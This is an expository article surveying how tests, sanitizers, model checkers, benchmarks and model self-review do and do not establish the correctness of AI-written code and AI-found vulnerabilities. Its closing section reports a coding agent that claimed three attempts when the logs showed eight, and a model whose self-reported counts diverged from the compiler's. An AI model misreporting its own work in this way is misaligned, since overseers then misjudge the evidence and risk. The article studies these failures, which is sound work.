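Another check is to rerun the input after fixing the suspected bug. If changing `i <= n` to `i < n` makes the sanitizer report disappear, the input very likely triggered that bug. If the caller passed `n = 4` for a three-element array, the report remains after the change, so the cause is elsewhere. This check assumes that the fix removes the cause and doesn't merely stop the crash.

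*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such checks work on a large scale. Its benchmark has 344 known vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and the JavaScript engines of Chrome (V8) and Firefox (SpiderMonkey). The agent learns only which source files to examine and what kind of error to look for, whereas the earlier SEC-bench gave it a sanitizer report, which can name the faulty function. The agent has 90 minutes to produce an input that triggers the vulnerability. The harness then runs the input on the vulnerable, fixed and latest versions of the program.

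Three judges decided whether each attempt had triggered the right bug. The first accepted any crash of the vulnerable version. The second also required the fixed version to exit normally. The third was a language model that read the output from all three versions, along with the input and a description of the vulnerability. After people had reviewed the verdicts, 464 attempts by the six agents counted as successes. Adding up the results for all agents and programs gives these totals:

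| Judge | Accepted | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash before the fix | 581 | 117 | 0 |
| Crash before the fix, normal exit after it | 289 | 29 | 204 |
| Language model with output from all three versions | 455 | 4 | 13 |

The first judge accepts crashes from unrelated bugs. The second avoids most of these mistakes but rejects many valid inputs. For example, in one Linux case, the input caused the expected use of freed memory in the vulnerable version, but the fixed version still crashed because of a closely related bug. The latest version, which included later fixes, rejected the input without crashing. The second judge also rejects an input if the fixed version exits with a harmless error code or the test machine fails.

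These mistakes can distort comparisons between models. On V8, GPT-5.5 triggered 49 of the vulnerabilities, GPT-5.4 triggered 36 and Claude Opus 4.6 triggered 23. The second judge credited them with 18, 16 and 17, which made them look almost equally good.

Lee and colleagues also tried a more lenient rule, which requires a normal exit from either the fixed or the latest version, but it still wrongly accepted 61 attempts. A crash that disappears in a newer version may have come from a different bug that developers also fixed, so the judge has to compare the type and location of the error with the vulnerability in question. The language model's mistakes in doing this were all on Linux. It made none on the two JavaScript engines, where the reports give an exact file and line. The reviewers started from the model's verdicts, which may have favoured it in borderline cases, but they checked every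 rejected input that had crashed the vulnerable version.

An unexpected crash is sometimes more valuable than the expected one. A crash in the latest version of a program cannot come from a bug that its developers have already fixed completely. Lee and colleagues followed up such crashes and found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in V8.

### Whether an attacker can reach the error

A sanitizer report from a test that calls the faulty `sum` directly doesn't show that anyone outside the program can trigger the error, because every caller in the program might allocate a spare element.

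Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a system that, after confirming a bug in a shared library, assigns an agent to each program that uses the library. The agent follows the calls between the program and the library to decide whether an attacker's input can reach the bug. Cloudflare considers this the most important stage, and reports that models reason better when given separate prompts for whether the code is faulty and whether an attacker can reach it. It gives no figures for either claim.

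The Linux results in *SEC-bench Pro* show that a test's outcome can depend heavily on the privileges it runs with. An ordinary user should be able to trigger 98 of the 137 Linux vulnerabilities. In an earlier evaluation that ran every input with administrator rights, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 73 of the 98. When Lee and colleagues reran those 73 inputs as an ordinary user, 49 no longer worked. The original crashes were real, but they didn't demonstrate the vulnerabilities as described, because an administrator already controls the machine. In new runs that enforced the right privileges from the start, GPT-5.5 solved 78 of the 98.

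Some bugs in Firefox matter only if an attacker has already taken over the restricted process that displays web pages. To test for these bugs, Mozilla lets the model change Firefox's source code, provided that the changed code runs only inside that process. A harness should not normally change the code it tests, but here the changes simulate what such an attacker could do.

### How severe the error is

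The 112 Firefox bugs were "confirmed" only in the sense that they were real, and most were not vulnerabilities. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs that Claude had found, of which 22 were security flaws. Mozilla rated 14 of those flaws as high severity, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic explains that Mozilla had asked for all the crashing inputs in bulk, even those whose effect on security was uncertain, so the large share of bugs that were not vulnerabilities was not a failure of the method.

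Mozilla can give a bug a high rating without anyone having shown how to attack the program. An AddressSanitizer report of an error such as an out-of-bounds access or a use of freed memory is enough, if normal browsing can trigger the error. Mozilla assumes that an attacker with enough time could exploit any such error, which saves the work of investigating each one and avoids dismissing a dangerous bug by mistake. Of the 271 bugs in Firefox 150, 180 received the high rating. One such bug is usually not enough to compromise the browser, because Firefox has several layers of defence.

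For other software, Mythos Preview rated the severity of its own findings. Carlini and colleagues had security contractors review 198 of its reports. The contractors chose the same severity as the model for 89% of them and were within one level for 98%.

Later results were less favourable. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* presents figures compiled by Echo, a software security company. By May 22, 2026, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of the model's 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source projects and accepted 90.8% as real, though the ones they reviewed were probably not a random sample. Twenty-seven had received a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability, and for these Echo compared the model's ratings with those of independent scorers and the projects' maintainers:

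| Severity | Model's rating | Outside rating |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

The ratings differed for 14 of the 27, and in 13 of those the model's was too high. Exact agreement was therefore 48%, far below the contractors' 89%. The 27 cases are few and may differ from the 198 in other ways, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for all the findings. But the maintainers also knew things about how people use their software that are hard to learn from its code. The model rated a flaw in Temporal Server, a system for running workflows, as critical because the flaw could let an attacker control other users' workflows. The maintainers rated it as low, at 2.3 out of 10, because the attacker would need to already have a privileged internal credential and could affect only workflows the attacker knew about.

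## Errors that a clean run leaves undetected

A simple formula shows how much a series of passing runs can establish if the tests are independent and the harness detects every failure.

### What a hundred passing tests can show

Suppose a program fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs that a generator produces, and a harness draws *k* of them independently. Each test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them pass with probability

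(1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

A 95% confidence level means ruling out every failure rate at which *k* passes in a row would have a probability below 5%. The highest rate left solves (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *k* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*k*.

CNnotator accepts a specification after it passes 100 tests, but the specification could still be false on up to about 3% of the inputs that Bennet generates. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of passes, so lowering it to one in a million would take three million passes. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the same rule to surgeons for estimating the risk of a complication that none of their patients has had.

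A clean run is weaker evidence when the model has had several attempts. A specification that is false on 3% of inputs has about a 5% chance of passing 100 tests. If a model proposes six such specifications, the chance that at least one passes is about 25%. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) discusses this problem for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The operator wanted 99% confidence that the software would fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, which takes 4,603 tests without a failure. If the same test is repeated after every failure, the software will eventually pass, whatever its real failure rate. Littlewood and Wright therefore make the next test longer after an early failure. If the software fails on the 1,000th demand, the repaired version has to handle another 5,635 in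 a row.

Testing takes too long to verify much lower failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. If the system just meets that requirement, testers would wait more than a million years on average for the first failure when running one copy, or 114 years when running 10,000.

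### Inputs that the generator never produces

The bound applies only to inputs chosen the same way as the tests. Suppose a harness runs `sum` on arrays of up to ten elements, each between −100 and 100. No running total can exceed 1,000, while an `int` overflows only above 2,147,483,647. The failure rate on these inputs is zero, so the harness would never find the overflow. A company adding up its invoices in cents would reach that limit at about $21.5 million.

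A generator that picks each element uniformly from all possible `int` values would find an overflow almost at once, because a quarter of all pairs overflow when added. But it would produce any particular value, such as the smallest `int`, only about once in 4.3 billion draws. Test generators therefore often include extreme values deliberately.

Running more tests of the same kind does not solve this problem. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that a long series of passes may mean only that all the inputs were easy, or that the oracle missed failures. The assessor needs other evidence to rule out these explanations.

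*STADS* (2018) estimates the risk that remains after a fuzzer has found no crashes. It treats each path through the program as a species and calculates the chance that the next input follows a new path. In one example, this chance was about 2 in 100 million after 100 hours. *STADS* uses it as an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a new vulnerability. This assumes that a new bug comes with a new path, but in `sum`, a pair whose sum overflows follows the same path as the array {1, 2}, unless a sanitizer's overflow check adds a branch.

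Even a good estimate for a fuzzer is of little use for predicting what the program's users will encounter. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, therefore apply a similar estimate to reports from beta testers. They estimate the chance that the next user encounters an unknown defect as *s*/*n*, where *n* is the number of reports and *s* is the number of defects that appear in exactly one report. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 50 reports, the estimate averaged 8.1%, and the true value averaged 7.7%. Their upper bound holds only on average. In that simulation, the estimate was at least as high as the true value in just 57% of samples.

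### Four kinds of check on the same programs

Sanitizers detect only errors that the test inputs trigger, so a tool that searches for its own inputs might find some of the errors they miss. *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on VulBench-CPP, a dataset of 8,918 C++ programs for 851 programming competition tasks. Three models with downloadable weights (Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B) wrote 7,223 of the programs, and people wrote the other 1,695.

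The code was checked with the public tests for each task, static analysis, sanitizers and bounded model checking. The static analysers, cppcheck and clang-tidy, look for suspicious patterns in source code without running it. The sanitizers were AddressSanitizer and UBSan. The model checker, ESBMC, searches for failing inputs within a limited number of passes through each loop.

| Result | Model-written | Human-written |
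|---|---|---|
| Passed every test, of programs that ran at least one | 19% | 75% |
| Cppcheck warning with a weakness category | 38% | 45% |
| Clang-tidy warning about likely bugs | 30% | 59% |
| Sanitizer report, of programs that compiled | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| ESBMC error, of programs with a verdict | 56.9% | 60.1% |

The models' code looks worse only in the results from the tests and the sanitizers. Many of the static analysers' warnings are about code quality, and longer programs get more of them.

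The sanitizer percentages are too low for both groups because they include programs that compiled but had no tests to run. Among programs that ran at least one test, the sanitizers reported errors in 15.5% of the models' programs and 4.3% of the human ones. The odds of a report (its probability divided by the probability of no report) were about four times as high for the models' programs. Part of this difference arises because incorrect programs are more likely to cause sanitizer errors. Mahmud and colleagues adjusted for the share of tests each program passed and allowed for similarities between solutions to the same task. The odds ratio then fell to 2.15, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.52 to 3.03.

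The comparison still gives the human programmers an advantage, because the competitions had already accepted their solutions, while the models' programs were unfiltered first attempts. Among programs that passed every test, the order reverses, and the human programs have the higher error rate. Sanitizers reported errors in 14 of the models' 764 programs (1.8%) and 27 of the 748 human ones (3.6%). These groups are hard to compare because so few of the models' programs passed, but all 41 programs with reported errors gave the expected output. All three models are small by current standards, and Mahmud and colleagues make no claim about stronger ones.

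### Why the sanitizers and the model checker disagreed

After a similar adjustment, the odds of an ESBMC error were lower for the models' programs than for the human ones, with an odds ratio of 0.75. The two methods also flagged mostly different programs. Of the 4,962 programs that ran at least one test, the sanitizers flagged 657 and ESBMC flagged 1,280, but only 120 were the same. The Jaccard similarity divides the number that both flagged by the number that at least one flagged:

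120 / (657 + 1,280 − 120) ≈ 0.07.

A value of 1 would mean that they had flagged exactly the same programs.

ESBMC reached no verdict on 438 of the 537 programs that only the sanitizers flagged. It ran out of time on 290, could not parse 145 and stopped with an internal error on three. It found no errors within its limits in the other 99.

One of those 99 repeatedly subtracts a number's smallest prime divisor until the number reaches zero, and counts the steps in an `int`. For large inputs the count passes 2³¹ and overflows, which UBSan detected in three of the eight public tests. ESBMC followed each loop for only ten iterations and, with the settings used, did not warn that it had left the rest unexplored. ESBMC would easily find the overflow in `sum`, though, because two large elements are enough to cause it.

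Many of the errors that only ESBMC found involve inputs that the tasks do not allow. ESBMC treats a program's input as unrestricted, so it can choose the smallest `int` as the length of a list. In one of Gemma's programs, this makes `n - 1` overflow. The task excludes such a length, and an ordinary run would stop earlier, when the program tried to create a list with a negative number of elements. Integer overflow accounts for 1,261 of the 2,058 programs in which ESBMC reported an error. Without a precondition to restrict the input, it is unclear how many of these overflows are bugs.

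The sanitizers could not test 3,956 of the 8,918 programs, because 3,283 belonged to tasks without public tests and 673 did not compile. ESBMC examined all of these programs, but it gave a verdict for only 39.9% of the whole dataset.

A program's chance of getting a verdict also depended on who wrote it. At first, ESBMC could not parse 90% of the human programs, compared with 23% of Gemma's. The main cause was a single header file that competition programmers often include but Gemma never used. Mahmud and colleagues replaced it and made two other edits that did not change what the programs do. ESBMC then gave a verdict for 59% of the human programs and for 33% to 39% of each model's. The percentages in the table describe different subsets of programs, so ESBMC's result is poor evidence that the models write safer code. It is still worth running both tools, as long as "no verdict" does not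 count as a pass.

### Patches that stop the crash but break the feature

Whether a program does its particular job is a matter for its own tests, which may not cover the behaviour in question.

In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) asked models to repair 112 old bugs in 84 projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust. For each patch, the harness ran the proof-of-concept input ten times to see whether the program still crashed, and then ran the project's existing tests. Finally, it ran tests that the models had not seen, which the developers had added when they fixed the bug.

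| Model | Crash stopped | Existing tests passed | Developers' new tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

With Opus 4.7, about a third of the patches that stopped the crash failed the developers' new tests. The existing tests hardly helped identify the failing patches.

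A bug in PHP's `range()` function shows how this can happen. The function returns a list of values between two endpoints, which may be numbers or strings. To decide how to treat them, the faulty code added their internal type numbers, which are 5 for a decimal number, 6 for a string and 7 for an array. If the sum was less than 12, it treated the endpoints as numbers. The proof of concept, `range(9.9, [])`, passes a decimal number and an empty array, whose type numbers add up to 12, so PHP tried to read both as strings and crashed.

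The developers replaced the sum with a direct check of each endpoint's type. Another possible patch leaves the sum in place and raises an error just before the dangerous read if either endpoint is not a string. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But PHP should also accept `range(9.9, '0')`, convert the string to a number and count down from 9.9. Inside `range()`, a one-digit string has type number 7, because it could be either text or a number, so this call also reaches the faulty code. The call returns the right list with the developers' patch but raises an error with the other. The test the developers added checks for this exact list, so only their patch passes.

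Better information about the crash mainly helped the models stop it. When Claude Sonnet 4.0 received the proof of concept as readable Go code, the share of Go crashes it stopped rose from 69% to 95%, but the share of its patches that passed the developers' tests rose only from 42% to 48%.

Le and colleagues warn that the developers' tests may be incomplete or too narrow. A good patch could fail a test just by wording an error message differently, so not every patch that fails is wrong. The researchers also chose only bugs for which the developers had added tests, and these bugs probably come from better-maintained projects than average.

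Many fixes come without a new test, and a test suite with no test for the bug cannot distinguish a fix from no change at all. Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, had models recreate 212 small changes to eight C projects, including the video library FFmpeg. They could run FFmpeg's tests on 56 of GPT-4o's patches, and all 56 passed. But two doctoral students read all 75 of its FFmpeg patches and judged only ten correct, so at least 46 wrong patches passed. In eight cases GPT-4o had not changed the code at all. GPT-4o is an old model and a current one would do better, but the tests would be no better at detecting its mistakes.

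### Stronger tests and wrong tests

Benchmark tests have also missed errors. HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks from 2021, became a standard measure of how well models write code. In 2023, EvalPlus added many more tests and exposed wrong programs that the original tests had accepted. Across 32 of the tasks, it added 22,387 inputs to the original 424.

The extra tests still reject programs that the original tests accept. In October 2026, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return*, ran the expanded test suite on programs by two recent models, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and gpt-oss-120b. Each model wrote 128 programs for 32 tasks. The original tests accepted 123 programs from each model. With the added tests, the number fell to 119 for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and 113 for gpt-oss-120b.

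VeriScale strengthened the tests for VERINA's Lean tasks. TCGBench measures how well models write test inputs, including inputs that expose bugs in human competition programs. LiveCodeBench and CodeElo use newer tasks, which models are less likely to have seen in training, but new tasks can still have weak tests.

More tests help only if their expected answers are right. Usami and colleagues also had the two models write at least three tests for each of their own programs. Of the programs that passed the expanded HumanEval tests, 54 failed the tests that their own model had written. To find out whether the program or the test was at fault, they replaced each program with the benchmark's reference solution and ran the same tests again:

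| Result with the reference solution | Number |
|---|---|
| Failed because an expected condition did not hold | 28 |
| Failed because the test could not find the module it tried to import | 23 |
| Ended early | 2 |
| Passed | 1 |

In 53 of the 54 cases, the test still failed when run with a correct solution. But the expected answers in many of these tests were not wrong. The prompt had not told the models how the harness would combine the program and its tests, so 23 tests tried to import a module that did not exist. When the harness supplied a module with the expected name, 21 of the 23 reference solutions passed. These were failures of the harness, and a clearer prompt could have prevented them.

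The other 28 each contained at least one expected value that differed from the reference solution's answer. One task is to add up the character codes of the capital letters in a string. For "woArBld" the answer is 65 for A plus 66 for B, or 131. The model's test gave 213 as the expected value, which would be correct only if the string also contained a capital R (code 82). In two other cases, the same set of tests required `rounded_avg(1, 2)` to return both "0b1" and "0b10", which no ordinary function can do. Usami and colleagues found 34 such differences in all. Three involved inputs that the task does not allow and two were within the permitted rounding error, which leaves 29 real disagreements.

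Wrong programs can also pass their own tests. Usami and colleagues repeated the experiment with another 32 tasks. For each model in both sets of tasks, 5% to 8% of the programs that passed their own tests, and whose tests met a basic requirement for form, failed the expanded HumanEval tests. These failures were concentrated in a few tasks, so the rates may not apply elsewhere. But in both sets, more correct programs failed the models' tests than wrong programs passed them, so when a model-written test fails, it is worth checking the expected answer before changing the code.

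Even a reference solution can be wrong. While preparing a further set of tasks, Usami and colleagues found that one reference solution, meant to find where a polynomial equals zero, failed seven of its 788 added tests. For one input, it returned a point where the polynomial is about −143. The other 163 reference solutions passed all their tests, but the team dropped the whole set before generating any programs.

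A harness can also reject a correct patch without running a test. In one case that Le and colleagues describe, a model fixed a bug in the Go web framework Fiber and improved the existing test for it. The harness could not insert the developers' test into the same file because the text had changed, so it recorded a failure. Such conflicts affected up to 32% of cases in one full run. Their harness now restores the original test files before inserting the developers' tests.

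### Translations that nobody compared on the right input

A working program can provide the expected outputs for testing its translation into another language. Many projects use language models to translate C into Rust, and each reports a success rate based on its own checks. In *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, Hassnain (2026) examined 34 such systems. Only one system's check had been tested on translations known to be wrong. For eleven systems, both the original C and the translated Rust had been released in a form that others could run, and Hassnain retested all eleven.

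The new harnesses ran the C and Rust code on the same generated inputs and compared every output. Where the C code has undefined behaviour, any result from the Rust code is acceptable, so a difference counted only if the C code ran without a sanitizer report under two compilers and gave the same result at three levels of optimisation.

All eleven systems had released faulty translations. Hassnain found 160 defects in 126 translations, including 93 that caused wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations. For 81 of these, the released check had never compared the original program with its translation on an input that exposes the defect.

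In one translation from C to Rust by a system called VERT, the C function calculates *n*(2*n* − 1), but the Rust version calculates *n*², so for *n* = 3 the C returns 15 and the Rust returns 9. According to VERT's records, this translation passed both a fuzzer and a model checker. The model checker was supposed to compare the programs for *n* = 0 and *n* = 1, where the two formulas agree. It never reached the line that compares the results, because its harness first ran the Rust with *n* = 12. The check therefore passed without testing anything, as happens when a specification has an impossible precondition. The fuzzer, as released, only replayed saved inputs, and hardly any of the translations came with some.

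Other checks ran the right input but compared too little of the result. In a poker program translated by the system SACTOR, the test detected the error and printed a message but still ended with the exit code for success, and SACTOR read only the exit code. When RustMap translated the compression program bzip2, its check first passed the Rust version's output through a recovery tool, which repaired the damage that the check should have found. The checks Hassnain looked at that had compared the full output on an input that exposed the error had worked. FLOURINE's fuzzer, for example, had rejected all six of its faulty translations, but the developers released the rejected files by mistake.

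These results treat the original C as correct. In 12 cases the Rust differed because it fixed a bug in the C or followed a recorded expected answer, so not all of the 160 defects would cause problems for a user.

Hassnain also measured how many errors the new harnesses would miss, by planting small bugs in translations that had agreed with the original C code. The harness for the system PtrTrans caught 91% of these bugs, but the one for C2SaferRust, which translates standard Unix tools, caught only 20%. Most of the bugs it missed were in code that none of its inputs reached. The released translations therefore probably contain more defects than the 160 that Hassnain found.

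## Asking a model to judge its own output

A model that reads a program can examine lines that no test input reaches. It needs no compiler, harness or expected values, and it can examine code that can't be run. In self-critique, the model that wrote the code also judges it. Asked whether the faulty `sum` is correct, it might reply that `i <= n` reads one element too many. It might instead approve the faulty version, or object to the correct one.

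Researchers have argued since 2023 about how much a model's judgment of its own output is worth, and they often confuse different abilities. A model may tell right code from wrong without being able to locate the fault. It may repair a fault it would never have noticed. It may also describe its work inaccurately even when the work is good.

### The case against a second reading

The argument against self-critique starts from the premise that judging code takes the same knowledge as writing it. Whoever writes or checks the loop in `sum` has to know that C numbers array elements from 0. If the premise is right, a model will make the same errors in both roles. For example, a model that treats `a[n]` as the last element will write `i <= n` and then approve it. The final premise is that rereading yields no new evidence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes correction without an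 independent observation as one more inference from largely the same record. An AddressSanitizer report, by contrast, contains information that did not come from the model.

The first premise fails for problems whose answers are easy to check. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku grid by looking for repeated digits, without knowing how to solve one. But someone who doesn't know the answer to a question of fact can't confirm it either. With code, the difficulty depends on the claim. A judge can check that `sum` fails on a three-element array with `n = 3` by following the loop and counting four reads. The claim that `sum` is correct covers every permitted input, and a judge who has never heard of signed overflow will miss it just as the author did. Checking is therefore much easier than producing an answer when someone has named a failing input, but not obviously easier when the judge has to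 decide whether one exists.

The second premise applies to misconceptions more than to slips. Models choose their words partly at random, so a model might write `<=` instead of `<` once in fifty attempts. A second reading would probably catch that slip. But if the model misreads the task in the same way every time, it may approve the error every time it rereads its output. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction in statistical terms, noting that more samples can reduce random variation but don't change a shared systematic error.

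The third premise is true but proves less than it seems to. A mathematician who rereads a proof gathers no new data but may still find a gap, having not worked out every consequence the first time. Rereading can also help a model if the model does more work the second time, but small models often don't. In *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), small code models that saw only their own failing program did worse on the next attempt than models that started again without seeing it. Adding facts from a test run removed this disadvantage.

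### What a judge adds to a solver

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 models as solvers and judges on nine sets of problems in logic, mathematics and general knowledge, though not in programming. They measured the benefit of a judge by its "verifier gain":

gain = (share of accepted answers that are right) − (share of all answers that are right).

Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 problems right, and the judge accepts 50 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. Of the 60 accepted answers, 83% are right, a gain of 23 percentage points over the solver's 60%. A judge that accepts every answer has 60% accuracy but zero gain, so accuracy alone can make a useless judge seem adequate.

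The gain was smallest when models judged their own answers, somewhat larger for answers from related models, and largest for answers from a different family of models. Better solvers did not gain more from judging themselves, and were more likely than weaker ones to accept their own wrong answers. Judges also accepted more wrong answers when the solver's solutions resembled their own. These results support the premise about shared errors. The first premise gets only partial support, since mathematics and logic puzzles, where checking is often easier, gained more than questions of fact.

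Self-judgment may also bring small gains because some models have already checked their work. Lu and colleagues searched the solvers' outputs for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek-R1's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 learned to reason this way through additional training, which also made it a much better solver. If part of that improvement comes from checking, the trained model already corrects errors in its first answer, leaving few for a separate check to find. However, the phrases show only that the model wrote about checking, not that the checks worked.

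### Reviewers that reject correct code

One might expect a model to be too kind to code, but the opposite error can be far more common. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, took more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one, and asked five models whether each program met its description. The models could not run anything. One prompt asked only for yes or no, another also for an explanation, and the longest also for a corrected program if the answer was no. On the HumanEval tasks, three of the models rejected this share of the correct programs:

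| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |

The same models accepted fewer than 9% of the faulty programs with any of the prompts, and the longest prompt reduced that share further. The reduction was not worth the increase in correct programs rejected. On MBPP, a larger collection of basic Python problems, GPT-4o accepted 19 faulty programs and rejected 184 correct ones when asked only for a verdict. With the longest prompt, it accepted almost no faulty programs but rejected 451 correct ones.

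Both longer prompts call for the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation could not have improved the verdict. The instruction to find and fix faults alone seems to have made the models stricter. The result is therefore little evidence about models that reason before answering.

Jin and Chen sorted the explanations for 4,190 false rejections. Of these, 48% cited an alleged error in the program's logic, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. Another 14% cited a requirement that was not in the task, and 13% cited an alleged mistake at a boundary. An example of a boundary complaint would be that the correct `i < n` in `sum` should be `i <= n`. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Jin and Chen acknowledge that some of the rejections may be defensible, because a short description can have a second reasonable reading that the "correct" program does not satisfy.

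Unlike an explanation, a proposed fix can be run. Jin and Chen's filter runs the original program and the model's fix on the same tests. If the original passes and the fix either behaves identically or fails, the filter overturns the model's rejection of the original. Averaged over the five models, this cut false rejections from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, but it also let through slightly more faulty programs. The filter uses the benchmarks' own tests, so much of the improvement comes from them, and the model's verdict is unnecessary where good tests already exist.

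Models can be too lenient as well as too strict. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had two models each judge its own programs. On LiveCodeBench, 80% of gpt-oss-20b's programs passed the tests, but the model approved only 45%. On BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that call software libraries, 40% of Qwen3-Coder-30B's programs passed, but the model approved 72%. A user therefore can't discount a model's approvals or objections by a fixed amount. The two models scored between 57% and 74% on the average of their accuracy on correct programs and their accuracy on incorrect ones, a measure on which guessing scores 50%.

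A model's measured bias also depends on what its verdicts are compared with. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, Tang (2026) had Claude Opus audit whether programs obeyed instructions such as "use CSS Modules for all styling", and compared its verdicts with those of a rule-based script. Where they disagreed, Opus was more lenient 29 times and stricter 11 times. Overall compliance was 96.3% according to Opus and 95.0% according to the script. Tang later found bugs in the script and reduced its count of violations from 73 to 47 out of 1,482 checks. The 95.0% figure matches the earlier count. The corrected count gives 96.8%, slightly above the figure from Opus, so much of the apparent leniency may have come from bugs in the script.

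### Noticing a fault and repairing it

A model can judge code poorly and still repair it fairly well. In *Helping LLMs improve code generation using feedback from testing and static analysis*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2026) adapted 100 MBPP tasks to C and gave them to four models from 2023 and 2024: Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and two sizes of Llama 3. All four models' programs compiled for 89 of the tasks, and 201 of those 356 programs (56%) passed every test.

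Each model then judged all 356 programs without being told which model had written them. Answering "yes" every time would have been right for 56% of the programs. Gemma almost always answered "yes", and the smaller Llama almost always answered "no". The best judge, Llama 3 70B, was right for 64% to 67% of the programs, depending on which model had written them. Dolcetti and colleagues found no sign that models preferred their own code. Even so, a judge can be less useful on its own code. By Lu and colleagues' measure, Llama 3 70B's verdicts had a gain of about 3 points on its own programs and 14 on Gemma's, though 89 programs from each model are too few to be sure of the difference.

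The models did no better with safety problems. The static analyser Infer had reported 44 of these, such as possible null pointer accesses, and five were false alarms. When asked about each type of problem in each program, Llama 3 70B found five of the 25 real cases. Gemma found 23, but only by answering "yes" to most of the questions.

For the repairs, Dolcetti and colleagues told the models what was wrong. Llama 3 70B received one failed test at a time, for up to six rounds, and repaired 92 of the 155 incorrect programs (59%). Given Infer's reports, it removed 39 of the 44 warnings. Infer does not run the program, so information from outside the model was what helped, whether or not it came from a run. The 59% is probably somewhat too high, because a repair counted as successful if the program passed the task's tests. Each task had about three, and the model had seen the ones that failed,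 so a program that treated those inputs as special cases would pass.

When a test fails, the model doesn't have to judge whether anything is wrong, which is the hardest question, and it has fewer places to look for the error. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) cites earlier work by Tyen and colleagues in which models often failed to locate an error but could correct it once told where it was.

Jin and Chen found a similar gap between symptoms and causes. When GPT-4o correctly rejected a faulty HumanEval program, its explanation matched the recorded symptom in 98% of cases but the recorded type of bug in only 59%. Symptoms are easy to match because there are only a few broad ones, such as "incorrect output". The 59% may also be too low, because an explanation can be good enough for a programmer to fix the bug and still count as wrong. For example, one program counts the digits of a number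 in a loop that should continue until the number reaches 0 but stops at 12. A model's explanation described this error exactly, but it counted as a wrong diagnosis because it called the bug missing logic and the benchmark's label was a wrong value.

### Reporting what was done

A coding agent told Byrnes and Dodds that it had made three attempts at a specification, but the logs showed eight. The specification it produced may still have been correct, but passing the tests is weaker evidence of that after more attempts. If every attempt is a specification that is false on 3% of inputs, the chance that at least one passes 100 tests is about 14% with three attempts and 32% with eight. Anyone relying on the agent's count would have underestimated this risk by more than half. This is a single case and doesn't show how often agents misreport.

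Bedell, Siavash and Moin (2026), in *LLM4C2Rust*, compared models' reports with measurements more systematically. Three models translated seven standard Unix programs from C into Rust and then revised the translations to make them safer. Each model also counted the raw pointer dereferences in both versions, meaning the places where the program accesses memory through a pointer that Rust doesn't check. Bedell and colleagues then counted the related error messages from the Rust compiler. Added up over the seven programs, the counts were:

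| Model | Model's count, before and after revision | Compiler's count, before and after revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70 → 7 | 75 → 1 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 21 → 5 | 5 → 0 |
| o3-mini | 85 → 38 | 15 → 36 |

GPT-4o's account was roughly right. According to o3-mini, its revisions had removed more than half of the dereferences, but the compiler counted more than twice as many as before. Bedell and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to hallucination.

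The compiler and the model count different things, however. The Rust compiler gives no error for raw pointer dereferences inside a block marked `unsafe`, and the models were free to use such blocks in the first version. For the program `head`, o3-mini counted 16 dereferences in its first version and the compiler reported none, but that version had 51 lines of unsafe code, so the model's count may well be closer to the truth. After the revision, when the two counts should differ less, they are 38 and 36. The study shows that the counts differ, but not how much of the difference comes from the model's mistakes.

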